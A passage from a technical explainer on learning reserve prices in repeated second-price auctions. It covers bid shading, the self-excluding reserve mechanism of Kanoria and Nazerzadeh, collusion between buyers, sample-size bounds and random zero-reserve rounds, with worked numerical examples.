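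When her value is below 1/2, she bids above it. At a value of 0.1 she bids 0.278 and pays at least 0.25 if she wins. She loses money on average when her value is below about 0.26. But her reserve halves, and with one truthful rival her utility rises from 0.083 to 0.132 a round (57%). Nearly all of the gain comes from rounds in which her value is above 1/2 and she pays less than before.

The buyer pays the same on average, spread over more sales, so the seller's revenue does not change. The buyer's gain comes from winning items that used to go unsold. A seller who tested only for underbidding or tracked only revenue would miss this strategy, so the check should raise a buyer's low bids as well as cut her high ones.

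The buyer can do this without knowing anything about her rivals. If she knows the distribution of their bids, she can do better, earning 0.147, by bidding her value v when it is above about 0.8 and 0.16/(1 − v) when it is below. This means she overbids when her value is under 0.2 and underbids when it is between 0.2 and 0.8. Competition reduces these gains. In the survey by Nedelec and colleagues, the gain from the simpler strategy is 57% with two buyers in all, 33% with three and 20% with four.

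If both buyers use the simple version, the seller still earns 5/12 and each buyer earns 1/8. But this is not an equilibrium, since each buyer could gain by moving her threshold. Nedelec and colleagues prove that when all buyers have the same value distribution, strategies of this type have exactly one symmetric equilibrium, in which the buyers and the seller earn what they would with no reserve. Pingzhong Tang and Yulong Zeng reached the same result independently. With two uniform buyers, the threshold is 3/4. Each buyer bids truthfully above it and 0.1875/(1 − v) below it, and faces a reserve of 0.1875 that never stops a sale. Each buyer earns 1/6 and the seller earns 1/3, so the seller gains nothing by learning from the bids.

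The result assumes that every buyer is this sophisticated and that the seller keeps treating the bids as the buyers' true values. Nedelec and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that only a few buyers can bid this way in practice. A seller who noticed the unusual cluster of bids could also change the rule.

Good strategies are harder to find by computer than the formulas suggest, because a tiny change in the buyer's bids can make the seller's reserve jump, which is also why 0.378 was so much worse than 0.379. Nedelec, El Karoui and Perchet (2019), in *Learning to bid in revenue-maximizing auctions*, describe a bid distribution for which two very different reserves earn the seller the same revenue. A tiny change in the buyer's bids raises the lowest value at which she can win from 0.18 to 0.58 and cuts her utility from 0.14 to 0.09. They smoothed these jumps and trained a small neural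 network to bid. Against one truthful rival with uniform values, the network earned 0.141 a round, close to what the best strategy known from theory earns.

The same network gained far more in Myerson's auction for unequal buyers, where the seller uses each buyer's bid distribution to decide who wins and what the winner pays. Its utility there was almost three times that of truthful bidding. *Explicit shading strategies for repeated truthful auctions* (Abeille, Calauzenes and colleagues, 2018) had already shown that a buyer does better in that auction by scaling down her bids than by bidding truthfully. With n buyers whose values are uniformly distributed, a buyer who cuts her bids by 1% raises her average utility by roughly 0.01·(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)/(2n), which is 0.0019 for two buyers and 0.0005 for ten.

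### When each buyer supplies little of the data

In the examples so far, one buyer has supplied half of the bids or all of them. Deng, Lavi and colleagues (2020), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling*, studied what happens when her share is small. Their seller pools N past bids and sets the pool's monopoly price as a common reserve, but excludes the few highest bids as candidate prices so that they cannot set the reserve.

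They measure a buyer's influence by the largest percentage by which she can lower the reserve by changing m of the N bids. In symbols, this is

1 − (lowest reserve she can bring about) / (reserve if she bids truthfully),

taken at the least favourable values she might have and averaged over everyone else's. If the value distribution has a monotone hazard rate, a condition met by the uniform, exponential and normal distributions, the measure is at most of order m·log³N/√N. For any distribution between 1 and some upper limit D, the bound shrinks more slowly, with the cube root of N, and grows steeply with D. Both results require m to be small compared with √N.

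A simple case shows why the influence does not vanish faster. Suppose each buyer values the item at $1 or $2 with equal probability. A reserve of $2 sells half as often as a reserve of $1 and earns the same on average, so the seller's choice depends on whether more than half of the recorded bids are $2. A buyer with a value of $2 can halve the reserve by bidding $1 if that one bid changes whether the $2 bids are a majority. With N bids, the chance of that is about 0.8/√N, which is 8% for 100 bids and 0.8% for 10,000.

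Deng and colleagues apply the measure to a seller who first runs auctions without a reserve to collect bids, then fixes a reserve for all remaining rounds. A buyer can gain at most her influence on the reserve, times the largest possible value, times the number of later auctions she takes part in. The first phase must be long enough to limit each buyer's influence on the reserve but short enough not to give up much revenue. With T total rounds, a first phase of roughly T^(2/3) rounds leaves a revenue shortfall that shrinks like T^(−1/3) and a possible gain from misreporting that shrinks like T^(−2/9), apart from logarithmic factors. At the second rate, a thousand times as many rounds reduces the bound on the gain by a factor of less than five.

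These guarantees establish only approximate truthfulness, and they assume that a buyer will not misreport for a negligible gain. They are also worst-case bounds with large constants. For values between 1 and D, the first phase must be long compared with D¹¹, which is 100 billion when D is 10. Real incentives to misreport may well be much weaker than the bound allows.

The requirement on m matters more in practice. Out of a million recorded bids, a buyer must have supplied well under a thousand. This fits a marketplace with many occasional buyers, only two or three of whom compete for any one item. A common reserve there can be valuable but hard for any one buyer to move. In the example of two permanent buyers, each supplies half the bids however long the window is, so more data makes the learned reserve more precise but no harder for either of them to manipulate.

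## Setting each buyer's reserve from the other buyers' bids

Under an ordinary learning rule, a buyer can gain by shading her bids because low bids today reduce the reserve she faces tomorrow. *Incentive-Compatible Learning of Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* (Kanoria and Nazerzadeh, 2021), the published version of *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, removes that link with the Highest-Only Self-Excluding Reserve-Price mechanism. The seller computes each buyer's personal reserve only from the other buyers' bids, and only the highest bidder can win.

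### The procedure

In each round the seller takes three steps.

1. For each buyer, pool all the bids that the other buyers made in the last W rounds. With n buyers, the pool holds (n − 1)W bids, and it does not matter who made which.
2. Set the buyer's reserve at the monopoly price of that pool.
3. Take the new bids and find the highest. If the highest bidder meets her own reserve, she wins and pays the larger of that reserve and the highest rival bid. If she does not, the item goes unsold.

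As before, the seller commits to the formula in advance, and buyers do not see the current reserves before they bid. In the first round, when no bids are on record, the seller can use any fixed reserve.

Suppose three buyers have each made two bids. The table shows how many dollars the seller would have earned by offering each price in a buyer's pool to every bid in that pool.

| Buyer | Her past bids | Pool that sets her reserve | Revenue at each of those prices | Her reserve |
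|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 4 | 10, 6, 5, 3 | 10, 12, 15, 12 | 5 |
| B | 6, 5 | 10, 9, 4, 3 | 10, 18, 12, 12 | 9 |
| C | 10, 3 | 9, 6, 5, 4 | 9, 12, 15, 16 | 4 |

Three of the four bids in A's pool are at least $5, so a price of $5 earns $15, more than any other price would. Now A bids $7, B bids $8 and C bids $6. B bids the most, but her bid is below her reserve of $9, so the item goes unsold, even though A and C both bid more than their own reserves. A seller who first removed the buyers who bid below their reserves would drop B and sell to A for $6.

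The three reserves are far apart because each is calculated from only four bids. If the buyers had similar values and the seller had thousands of bids, the three pools would have nearly the same monopoly price.

If A's past bids had been $1 and $1 instead of $9 and $4, her own reserve would still be $5, but B's would rise from $9 to $10 and C's from $4 to $5. A buyer's bids can therefore change other buyers' reserves, but never her own.

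### Why a buyer gains nothing by misreporting

In each round, the price A must beat is the larger of her own reserve and the highest rival bid. Her reserve depends on her rivals' past bids. If her rivals bid truthfully from now on, their new bids equal their values, so her bids affect neither her reserve nor the highest rival bid. She therefore faces the same sequence of prices p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, whatever she bids.

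Her total utility is the sum of her utility in each round. Her bid in round 5 affects only whether she buys at p₅, and by the one-round proof, bidding her value is best in that round. Truthful bidding in every round therefore maximizes her total utility.

This argument depends on the highest-only rule. A's bids affect her rivals' reserves, but under this rule those reserves never determine whether she wins or what she pays. If a rival outbids her, she loses even if he misses his reserve.

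The argument holds for every possible run of rivals' values, not just on average. It applies to a buyer who dislikes risk, to one who cares more about this year than next, and to a series with a known last round. The reserve need not be the monopoly price, since any formula that uses only the other buyers' bids would work. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh add that a buyer need not know the distribution of values or the formula, and that the result still holds if buyers see past reserves and each other's past bids. Such disclosures can considerably change the outcome of repeated first-price auctions.

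The check from the previous section gives the same answer. With two buyers whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, a buyer who cuts all her bids by 10% leaves her reserve at 1/2, so she gains nothing in later rounds. She loses about 2.2 of the 83.3 she would earn per 1,000 rounds by bidding truthfully.

### What the guarantee says

Kanoria and Nazerzadeh call this property "periodic ex post incentive compatible". It means that after any history of bids, even one that includes misreports by her or anyone else, a buyer's best strategy is to bid truthfully from then on, provided that all the other buyers do the same. Past misreports may have distorted the current reserves, but she cannot undo them, and truthful bidding is still the best response to the prices she will face.

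This is stronger than an equilibrium that holds only at the start, because nothing unexpected that happens later gives a buyer a reason to stop bidding truthfully. It is weaker than dominance, which requires truthful bidding to be best against every strategy her rivals could use in the repeated game, including strategies that respond to her bids.

Suppose A values each item at $10 and B values each at $9 in two rounds without reserves. B plans to bid zero in the second round if A bids zero in the first, and to bid $9 otherwise. If A bids truthfully, she gains $1 in each round. If she bids zero in the first, she gives up $1 but gets the second item for free, a gain of $10. Truthful bidding is weakly dominant in each round on its own, but it is not the best strategy for the two rounds together. The guarantee excludes B's strategy by assuming that B will bid $9 whatever A does.

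### Why only the highest bidder can win

*A Field Guide to Personalized Reserve Prices* (Paes Leme, Pál and Vassilvitskii, 2016) compares two ways of applying personal reserves. The "lazy" version finds the highest bidder and then checks her reserve, so the item can go unsold even when another buyer would have paid her own reserve. The "eager" version removes the buyers who miss their reserves and then finds the highest bidder among the rest. The eager version always creates at least as much value, and it earns at least as much revenue when the bidders' values are independent or the bidders are alike. In simulations on real data, it earned more even with badly chosen reserves. According to Nedelec and colleagues, sellers generally use the eager version.

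The lazy version is easier to tune. The seller can choose each buyer's reserve separately and test changes in live auctions. But finding the best eager reserves is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. The two versions' revenues never differ by more than a factor of two.

These comparisons take the bids as given. When the seller learns the reserves from bids, the eager version gives buyers a reason to overbid, even if the seller sets each buyer's reserve using only the other buyers' bids. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh show this with two buyers whose values are uniform between 0 and 1. Buyer A bids truthfully. Buyer B bids truthfully when her value is below 1/2 and bids 1 when it is above.

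- Half of B's recorded bids are now 1. A reserve of 1 would have earned 1/2 a round on them, and a reserve of 1/2 or lower at most 1/4, so the seller sets A's reserve at 1.
- A can no longer win. B's reserve, computed from A's truthful bids, stays at 1/2.
- B buys at 1/2 whenever her value is above 1/2, and earns 1/8 a round on average instead of 1/12, a gain of 50%.

Overbidding costs B nothing here, because the only rival who could push the price above B's value is no longer in the auction. The seller's revenue falls from 5/12 to 1/4.

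B can also do this on a smaller scale. In the appendix to *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, she bids 1/2 + Δ whenever her value lies between 1/2 and 1/2 + Δ, which raises A's reserve to 1/2 + Δ. Her gain is Δ²/4 − Δ³/6 a round. For Δ = 0.1 this is 0.0023, or 2.8% of what she earns by bidding truthfully. The gain grows steadily with Δ, reaching the full 50% at Δ = 1/2.

Under the highest-only rule, B's overbidding also raises A's reserve to 1, but A's bid still counts towards the price. When B's value is above 1/2 and she bids 1, she always wins and pays A's bid or 1/2, whichever is larger. The price averages 5/8, which exceeds her value in some rounds. Her earnings fall from 1/12 to 1/16.

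The highest-only rule costs the seller nothing when all the reserves are equal, because if the highest bid is below the reserve, so are the others. It costs revenue only when the reserves differ, either because the seller has few bids or because the buyers have different values.

A buyer whose value is below her reserve still has no particular reason to report that value, because she loses with any bid below the reserve. Nedelec and colleagues point out that if all such buyers bid zero, the highest-only auction turns into an eager one. The incentive to raise rivals' reserves would then return. The next section deals with the low-value buyers' indifference among losing bids.

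### The conditions

The proof relies on more than the two features in the mechanism's name. A seller who wants to tell informed buyers that they cannot gain by misreporting must ensure the following.

- **A buyer's bids must not reach her own reserve by any route.** The formula should use what her rivals bid and not what they paid, because the price a rival paid may have been her own bid. An advertiser who bids through two accounts has another route, since low bids from one account reduce the reserve of the other unless the seller treats them as one buyer.
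- **The seller must stick to the formula.** A's past bids are the best evidence of what A will pay, so the seller has a reason to start using them later, especially if her values turn out to be higher than everyone else's. If A expects this, she will shade her bids from the start.
- **No buyer may have a binding budget.** A budget can make truthful bidding fail even if the seller learns nothing, and Kanoria and Nazerzadeh leave this case to future work.
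- **Buyers must care only about the items they win.** In the last example, B's overbidding under the highest-only rule costs her 0.021 a round, but it also takes away all of A's earnings of 0.083. An advertiser who wants to keep a competitor's advertisements off a site might find that worth paying for.
- **Rivals must bid truthfully and must not cooperate.** Cooperation deserves a closer look because the mechanism creates a new reason for it.

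The proof requires only that a buyer's bids do not influence her rivals' bids. Buyers' values need not be independent or come from the same distribution, although these stronger assumptions matter for the seller's revenue.

### Buyers who cooperate

Each buyer's bids set the others' reserves, so each can help the others by bidding low. With two buyers and uniform values, removing the reserves would double each buyer's earnings, from 1/12 to 1/6 a round.

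A simple way for the buyers to cooperate is for both to bid half their values. Each reserve then falls from 1/2 to 1/4, the same buyer wins in the same rounds as before, and every price halves. The table gives average earnings per round.

| Strategy | A | B | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bid their values | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.417 |
| Both bid half their values | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.208 |
| A bids her value, B bids half | 0.240 | 0 | 0.208 |

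Each buyer now earns more than the 1/6 she would earn without reserves, because she also pays less when her rival's bid sets the price.

Such a deal is fragile because each buyer does better by returning to truthful bidding, whether or not the other one does. In the last row, A bids truthfully while B continues to halve her bids. A keeps the low reserve set by B's bids and wins more often. B's reserve returns to 1/2, which is more than she ever bids, so she earns nothing.

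But the auctions continue, so B would soon notice that she no longer wins and could return to truthful bidding herself. This threat is credible because truthful bidding is a best response to truthful bidding after any history. If A cares enough about later rounds, the gain from a few rounds at 0.240 is smaller than the loss from a permanent drop from 0.188 to 0.083. The property that protects the seller from a single misreporting buyer also gives two patient buyers a way to enforce a deal. The mechanism therefore has other equilibria besides truthful bidding.

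The mechanism is still harder to exploit than a common reserve. Under the histogram method, one buyer could raise her earnings by 31% on her own. Under this mechanism she needs a partner, and each of them has to give up money in the current round to benefit the other.

### How much data the seller needs

Since the buyers have no reason to misreport, the seller can treat the pooled bids as values. The remaining question is how many are enough. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh prove that if the distribution has a monotone hazard rate, the mechanism earns at least a share 1 − ε of the revenue from the best fixed reserve once the window W is at least

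C·log(1/ε)/ε²,

where C is a constant that does not depend on the distribution. Halving the permitted loss therefore takes a little over four times as many rounds. They expect a few thousand items to be enough in practice.

For the wider class of regular distributions, the window must grow with 1/ε³, and the seller must not use the largest recorded bids as candidate reserves. If it does, a single extreme bid can set the reserve. For example, if a pool holds nine bids of $1 and one of $20, a reserve of $20 would have earned $20 and a reserve of $1 only $10.

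The proof starts with one buyer. With enough recorded bids, the share above each price is close to the true share, so the learned price earns nearly as much as the best one. When there are rivals, the price a buyer faces is the larger of her reserve and the highest rival bid. If the rival bid is above both the learned reserve and the ideal one, both reserves lead to the same price. In the other cases, the proportional loss is no larger than with a single buyer, because revenue rises to one peak and then falls as the price increases.

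The 1/ε² window is conservative. Huang, Mansour and Roughgarden (2014), in *Making the Most of Your Samples*, found that for one buyer with a monotone hazard rate, about 1/ε^(3/2) past values are necessary and sufficient, apart from logarithmic factors. For a loss of 1%, that means on the order of 1,000 past values instead of 10,000, which is fewer than the seller would need to accurately estimate the revenue from even a single price.

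A rough calculation explains why choosing a good price is easier than predicting its revenue. A price that differs from the best one by d loses only about d² in revenue, because the revenue curve is flat at its peak. To compare the two prices, the seller mainly needs to know what fraction of values lies between them. With N recorded values, the error in estimating that fraction is about √(d/N). Sampling error can hide the difference in revenue when √(d/N) is larger than d², which happens when d is below about N^(−1/3). The learned price is therefore typically off by about N^(−1/3) and loses about N^(−2/3) in revenue.

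In the example with two uniform buyers, a reserve learned from 100 rival bids has a typical error of 0.07, by the standard large-sample approximation. This error costs the seller a little over 1% of revenue. With 1,000 rival bids, the loss falls to about 0.25%.

*Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* also covers a series of T rounds in which the seller uses all the bids so far. Compared with knowing the distribution from the start, the seller loses at most on the order of √T·log T in total revenue, and at least roughly T^(1/3) when values are exponentially distributed. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, these bounds are about 14,000 and 100 rounds' worth of revenue. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh cautiously conjecture that the true loss is near the lower bound. The result of Huang and colleagues also suggests this, since per-round losses that shrink like t^(−2/3) add up to about T^(1/3).

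With n buyers, excluding a buyer's own bids gives up one nth of the data, which is half with two buyers but only a tenth with ten. *Learning Reserve Prices in Second-Price Auctions* (Jin, Lu and Xiao, 2019) shows that when a seller learns one common reserve for buyers with different distributions, the number of past auctions needed does not grow with the number of buyers. Only the two highest bids in an auction affect what a common reserve earns. Learning Myerson's optimal auction for buyers with different distributions, however, takes data in proportion to their number. The seller in the paper uses everyone's bids and ignores buyers' incentive to shade their bids, so the result concerns only the statistical side of the problem.

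### Buyers and items that differ

When one buyer tends to have higher values than the others, setting each buyer's reserve from the other buyers' bids makes her reserve too low, because it is learned only from buyers with lower values. The other buyers' reserves are too high, because they are learned partly from her bids.

Kanoria and Nazerzadeh consider an example where A's values are uniform between 0 and 1 and B's are uniform between δ and 1 + δ. The ideal reserves would be 1/2 for A and (1 + δ)/2 for B, but the mechanism gives A a reserve of (1 + δ)/2 and B a reserve of 1/2. Its revenue is (10 + 9δ − 3δ² + 4δ³)/24. They report that this is 0.54%, 1.9% and 3.9% below the revenue of Myerson's optimal auction when δ is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, respectively.

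Those figures are too low because the paper understates the average revenue of Myerson's optimal auction. This auction converts each buyer's value v into a score, here 2v − 1 for A and 2v − 1 − δ for B, and sells to the buyer with the highest score if it is positive. Its average revenue equals the average winning score, counting zero when nobody wins. A's score is uniform between −1 and 1, and B's is uniform between −1 + δ and 1 + δ. The average winning score is therefore (10 + 9δ + 6δ²)/24, whereas the paper has (10 + 9δ + 3δ² + 3δ³)/24. The corrected losses are about 1.35 to 1.45 times the paper's.

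| Shift δ | No reserve | Self-excluding reserves | Optimal auction | Loss against the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.379 | 0.453 | 0.457 | 0.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.415 | 0.488 | 0.502 | 2.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.552 | 5.3% |

About two thirds of the loss comes from the swapped reserves. The rest arises because a second-price auction, unlike Myerson's, does not handicap the stronger buyer. Still, at a shift of 0.2 the mechanism achieves about 84% of the optimal auction's gain over a sale without reserves.

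The error does not affect Kanoria and Nazerzadeh's general result that the loss is at most 2(n − 1)·f_max·δ², where f_max is the highest density of any buyer's values and δ is the largest difference between two buyers' scores at the same value. Small differences between buyers therefore cause very little loss, as in the table, where doubling the shift roughly quadruples the absolute loss.

The seller can lose a lot of revenue when the buyers' values differ greatly. Suppose A's values are uniform between $0 and $10 and B's between $0 and $1. A's reserve is then 50 cents and B's is $5, so B never buys. The seller earns about 58 cents a round on average, but would earn $2.50 by offering the item to A alone for $5. Buyers still have no reason to misreport, but the seller can't use A's own bids to raise A's reserve under this mechanism.

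Items may also differ in ways that matter to all buyers. A page about sports, for example, may be worth more to every advertiser than a page about gardening. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh extend the mechanism to values that consist of a common part, which depends on observable features of the item, and a private part. For each buyer, the seller uses the other buyers' bids to estimate how much each feature adds to the value, then converts their old bids to the current item. If he estimates that sports pages are worth $1 more, an old bid of $4 on a gardening page counts as $5. He sets the buyer's reserve slightly below the monopoly price of the converted bids, so that a small error in the estimate does not price the buyer out. The incentives are the same as before, because the buyer's own bids affect neither the estimate nor his reserve.

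A seller who can charge entrance fees could earn more. With two uniform buyers and no reserve, each buyer expects to earn 1/6 a round, so a seller who charges each of them 1/6 before they learn their values collects 1/3 in fees and 1/3 in prices, for a total of 2/3, which is all the value the auction creates. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh estimate each buyer's fee from the others' bids in an initial phase of N rounds. A buyer might then overbid in that phase to raise her rivals' fees and drive them away, much like B in the eager auction. To discourage this, the seller replaces any buyer who refuses the fee with that buyer's bid from a randomly chosen early round, and leaves the item unsold if that bid is the highest. The remaining incentive to misreport shrinks roughly like 1/√N. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh note that current advertising markets do not charge such fees.

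### When the low bids are missing

The mechanism uses all of the rivals' bids, including those below their reserves. A seller may not have those low bids if buyers see the reserve beforehand. *Offline Learning of Reserve Prices from Censored Bids* examines how much a seller can still learn, assuming that recorded bids equal buyers' true values.

Suppose values are uniform between 0 and 1, and the seller has never used a reserve below 0.7. He observes that 70% of buyers do not bid, and he sees how the bids of the other 30% are distributed. More auctions at the same reserve would make these figures more precise, but he would still learn nothing about how the values of the 70% who do not bid are spread between 0 and 0.7.

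Assuming a monotone hazard rate narrows the range of possible best reserves. The hazard rate at a price r is the density of values there divided by the share of values above it, and raising the reserve increases revenue as long as r times the hazard rate is below 1. At 0.7 the product is 0.7 × 1/0.3 = 2.33, so revenue is falling there and the best reserve must be lower. Given that 70% of the bids are missing, the paper's formulas place it between 0.30 and 0.64. The true best reserve is 0.5, but other distributions that fit the same records have best reserves elsewhere in that range. If the lowest past reserve had been 0.5 or less, the product there would have been at most 1, and the seller could have found the best reserve from the bids he had.

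When the records are consistent with a range of best reserves, the paper recommends the reserve that minimizes the largest possible loss. In one of its examples, each auction has three buyers, and 78% of buyers do not bid at a past reserve of 1. Two distributions that fit these records have best reserves of 0.50 and 0.67, and the paper recommends 0.62. A seller with N records can get close to the maximum loss guaranteed by this method, but the excess shrinks only like N^(−2/5), so a thousand times as much data reduces it by a factor of about 16.

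The paper tested its method on eBay auctions of Palm Pilot handhelds. The method learned a reserve from auctions that shared a high opening bid, and the paper evaluated that reserve on bids from auctions that had opened at a dollar or less. For opening bids of $150 to $240, the learned reserves lost 0.4% to 2.5% of the best possible revenue. Keeping the old opening bid lost almost nothing at $150, but 11% at $200 and 54% at $240.

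The method also needs the number of buyers who stayed away, which eBay does not record. The paper assumed that every auction attracted 12.5 potential bidders, the average in auctions with a very low opening bid. For opening bids of $10, $50 and $100, this assumption overestimated the share of missing bids, and at $50 the learned reserve lost 6.9%. A seller who plans to learn from such data should therefore count the buyers who look at an item without bidding.

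Some sellers learn even less, because they see only whether a buyer accepted a fixed price. For a single buyer whose value lies between 1 and some upper limit H, *Pricing Query Complexity of Multiplicative Revenue Approximation* (2026) shows that a seller who will accept losing a fraction ε of the best possible revenue needs roughly H/ε³ of these observations, compared with H/ε² if the seller sees the values themselves. At a permitted loss of 1%, the seller needs about a hundred times as many yes-or-no answers as truthful bids.

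## Adding occasional zero reserves so that truthful bidding is the only best response

Under the self-excluding mechanism, a buyer with a value of 0.4 and a reserve of 0.5 loses and earns nothing with any bid below 0.5, including her truthful bid of 0.4. Truthful bidding is one of her best responses, but so is every other losing bid, and bidding zero or staying away may be less trouble. The seller still records her bid and uses it to set her rivals' reserves.

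### What careless losing bids do to the reserves

Suppose two buyers have values uniform between 0 and 1, and each bids zero whenever her value is below her reserve of 1/2. Half of the recorded bids are then zero and the rest lie between 1/2 and 1. At first this does no harm, because 1/2 is still the price that would have earned the most from these bids.

If values fall and become uniform between 0 and 0.8, the best reserve is 0.4. But the seller has no recorded bids between 0 and 0.5, so a price of 0.4 appears to sell exactly as often as 0.5 and to earn less. The reserve stays at 0.5, and the seller earns 0.319 a round instead of 0.333, a loss of 4.4%. If values rise instead, the seller sees the higher bids and raises the reserve, so the learned reserve can go up but cannot come down again.

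Other careless bids can change a rival's reserve even when values stay the same. Suppose A bids truthfully, and B bids 0.26 whenever her value is below 1/2. On B's recorded bids, the seller would have earned 0.26 a round with a price of 0.26 but only 0.25 with a price of 1/2, so A's reserve falls to 0.26. A's average earnings rise from 0.083 to 0.158 a round, and the seller's revenue falls from 0.417 to 0.388. B loses nothing, because her own reserve is still 1/2 and she could not have bought profitably with a value below that.

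Low bids also matter when items differ and the seller uses bids to estimate how much each feature adds to an item's value. Suppose values are uniform between $0 and $4 on gardening pages and between $1 and $5 on sports pages, with reserves of $2 and $2.50. If buyers with values below the reserve bid zero, the average bid falls from $2 to $1.50 on gardening pages and from $3 to $2.34 on sports pages. The seller then estimates that a sports page is worth 84 cents more than a gardening page, when the true difference is $1.

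### The procedure

Kanoria and Nazerzadeh propose that the seller drop all reserves to zero in a small share of rounds, chosen at random, to give low-value buyers a reason to bid truthfully.

1. Before the first round, the seller announces the probability γ of a zero-reserve round along with the learning rule.
2. Before each round, the seller makes a random draw that comes up "zero reserve" with probability γ. The draw does not depend on any bids or on earlier draws, and the seller keeps the result secret.
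3. The buyers submit their bids.
4. The seller reveals the draw. In a zero-reserve round, the highest bidder wins and pays the highest rival bid. In an ordinary round, the self-excluding mechanism applies as before.
5. The seller adds the bids to the record, whichever kind of round it was.

In the earlier three-buyer example, A bid $7, B bid $8 and C bid $6, and the item went unsold because B's reserve was $9. In a zero-reserve round with the same bids, B would win and pay $7.

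The original guarantee still holds after this change. A buyer's bids affect neither her own reserve nor the draw. The price she has to beat is now random, but the one-round proof covers random reserves.

### What a misreport now costs

Take a buyer whose value v is below her reserve and who bids some other amount b, also below it. In an ordinary round she loses with either bid, so misreporting costs nothing. In a zero-reserve round the price to beat is the highest rival bid x, and the one-round cost formula applies. If h(x) is the density of x, her expected cost per round is

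γ ∫_b^v (v − x) h(x) dx.

With one truthful rival whose value is uniform between 0 and 1, this is γ(v − b)²/2. The table shows it for a buyer who has a value of 0.4 and faces a reserve of 0.5, with γ = 0.01.

| Her bid | Cost in an ordinary round | Cost in a zero-reserve round | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.0008 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0.00125 | 0.0000125 |
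| 0.4 (truthful) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.00125 | 0.0000125 |
| 0.6 | 0.065 | 0.02 | 0.065 |

The bid of 0.6 costs far more than the others because it also wins in ordinary rounds, at a price of at least 0.5. For bids below the reserve, only the zero-reserve rounds give the buyer a reason to bid truthfully, and that incentive is weak. Suppose the items are advertising views worth at most one cent each. In a million auctions where the buyer's value is 0.4 cents, she would lose $8 by bidding zero, $2 by bidding 0.2 cents and about 13 cents by bidding 0.35 cents.

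A buyer who bids zero whenever her value is below 1/2 gives up γ/48 a round on average. At γ = 0.01, that is 0.25% of what she earns by bidding truthfully.

### What the seller pays

In the two-buyer example, the seller earns 5/12 in an ordinary round and 1/3 in a zero-reserve round. The difference is 1/12, so adding zero-reserve rounds costs the seller γ/12 a round on average, or 0.2% of revenue at γ = 0.01.

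Kanoria and Nazerzadeh note that the loss is at most a fraction γ of revenue, because revenue in a zero-reserve round cannot fall below zero. With two or more buyers, such a round usually earns a good deal. For n buyers with uniform values, the seller loses γ/(2ⁿ(n + 1)) a round, and a buyer with a value v below the reserve who bids zero loses γvⁿ/n. The table shows both losses for γ = 0.01.

| Number of buyers | Seller's loss, share of revenue | Cost to a buyer with value 0.4 of bidding 0 |
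|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.0008 |
| 3 | 0.06% | 0.0002 |
| 5 | 0.008% | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 0.0000001 |

With more buyers, occasional zero reserves cost the seller less, but they also give a low-value buyer less reason to bid truthfully, since someone else will almost certainly outbid her. With ten buyers, the seller could set the reserve to zero in every round and lose only 0.01% of revenue. Even then, a buyer with a value of 0.4 would lose only 0.00001 a round by bidding zero.

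Zero-reserve rounds can earn back their cost if values change over time. In the example where values fell to a range between 0 and 0.8, truthful low bids would let the seller see that the best reserve is now 0.4. Switching to that reserve recovers 0.015 a round, while the zero-reserve rounds cost 0.0007 a round at γ = 0.01. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh suggest something similar for their mechanism with entrance fees. The seller could occasionally set the fees to zero at random and discard old data to follow slow changes in values.

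### Choosing γ

Since the buyer gains nothing in later rounds by misreporting, any γ above zero is enough in theory. In practice she may have small reasons to misreport that the model leaves out, such as saving the effort of working out a value she expects to be too low, or hiding her values from competitors who can see past bids.

Suppose that misreporting is worth k to her in each round. With one uniform rival, a misreport of size d costs her γd²/2, so the seller deters misreports of size d or more by choosing

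γ ≥ 2k/d².

The table takes k = 0.0001, which is a tenth of a cent if the items are worth up to $10.

| Smallest misreport deterred | γ needed | Seller's loss, share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.4% |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 1.6% |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 10% |

Halving the misreport the seller will tolerate quadruples both γ and the revenue loss, so no affordable γ will make buyers report low values accurately to the cent.

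The seller doesn't need that much precision. The monopoly price depends on how many recorded bids lie above each candidate price, so small errors in bids far below any plausible reserve do not change it. A seller sure that the reserve will never drop below 0.3 could use 0.3 instead of zero in the special rounds, which costs about a third as much in the two-buyer example. A buyer with a value of 0.4 would lose the same amount as before by bidding 0.35, but buyers with values below 0.3 would again have no reason to prefer one losing bid to another.

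We can use the same formula to check whether low-value buyers will take part. At γ = 0.01, a buyer with a value of 0.4 expects to earn only 0.0008 a round from bidding truthfully. If submitting a bid costs her more than that, she will stay away, and the seller will still be missing her low bids.

Laboratory evidence suggests that people often ignore incentives this small. Lusk and colleagues assigned 20 students values between 3 and 38 tokens. Each student bid in four rounds of a second-price auction and four rounds of a sale at a random price, earning tokens that served as tickets in a $30 lottery. In the second-price auction, students with low values bid further from their values, in percentage terms, than students with high values. Low-value students were also almost twice as far off in the second-price auction as in the random-price sale, although this difference was at best weakly significant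 in this small sample.

Shogren, Margolis and Koo (2001), in *A Random Nth-Price Auction*, found a similar pattern when they compared the second-price auction with one in which the seller draws a number n at random and sells one unit to each of the n − 1 highest bidders at the nth-highest bid. Buyers with low values sometimes win in this random auction. It worked better than the second-price auction for bidders whose values were far from the winning price, but worse for those whose values were near it. Parkhurst, Shogren and Dickinson, in *Negative Values in Vickrey Auctions*, found that bids in the random auction matched people's values on average but were imprecise. A seller who pools thousands of bids can tolerate some imprecision, but should not expect γ = 0.01 to make people bidding by hand report their values exactly.

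### What is proved

Suppose there are at least two buyers, a buyer's rivals bid truthfully from now on, and the highest rival value has some chance of falling in every part of the range of values. Then in every round, after any history of bids, bidding truthfully earns the buyer strictly more on average than any other bid.

In an ordinary round, the truthful bid does at least as well as any other bid. In a zero-reserve round, it does strictly better on average, because the highest rival bid can fall between the truthful bid and any other bid. A bidder's bids never change the prices she will face later, so she cannot make up the loss from an untruthful bid in later rounds.

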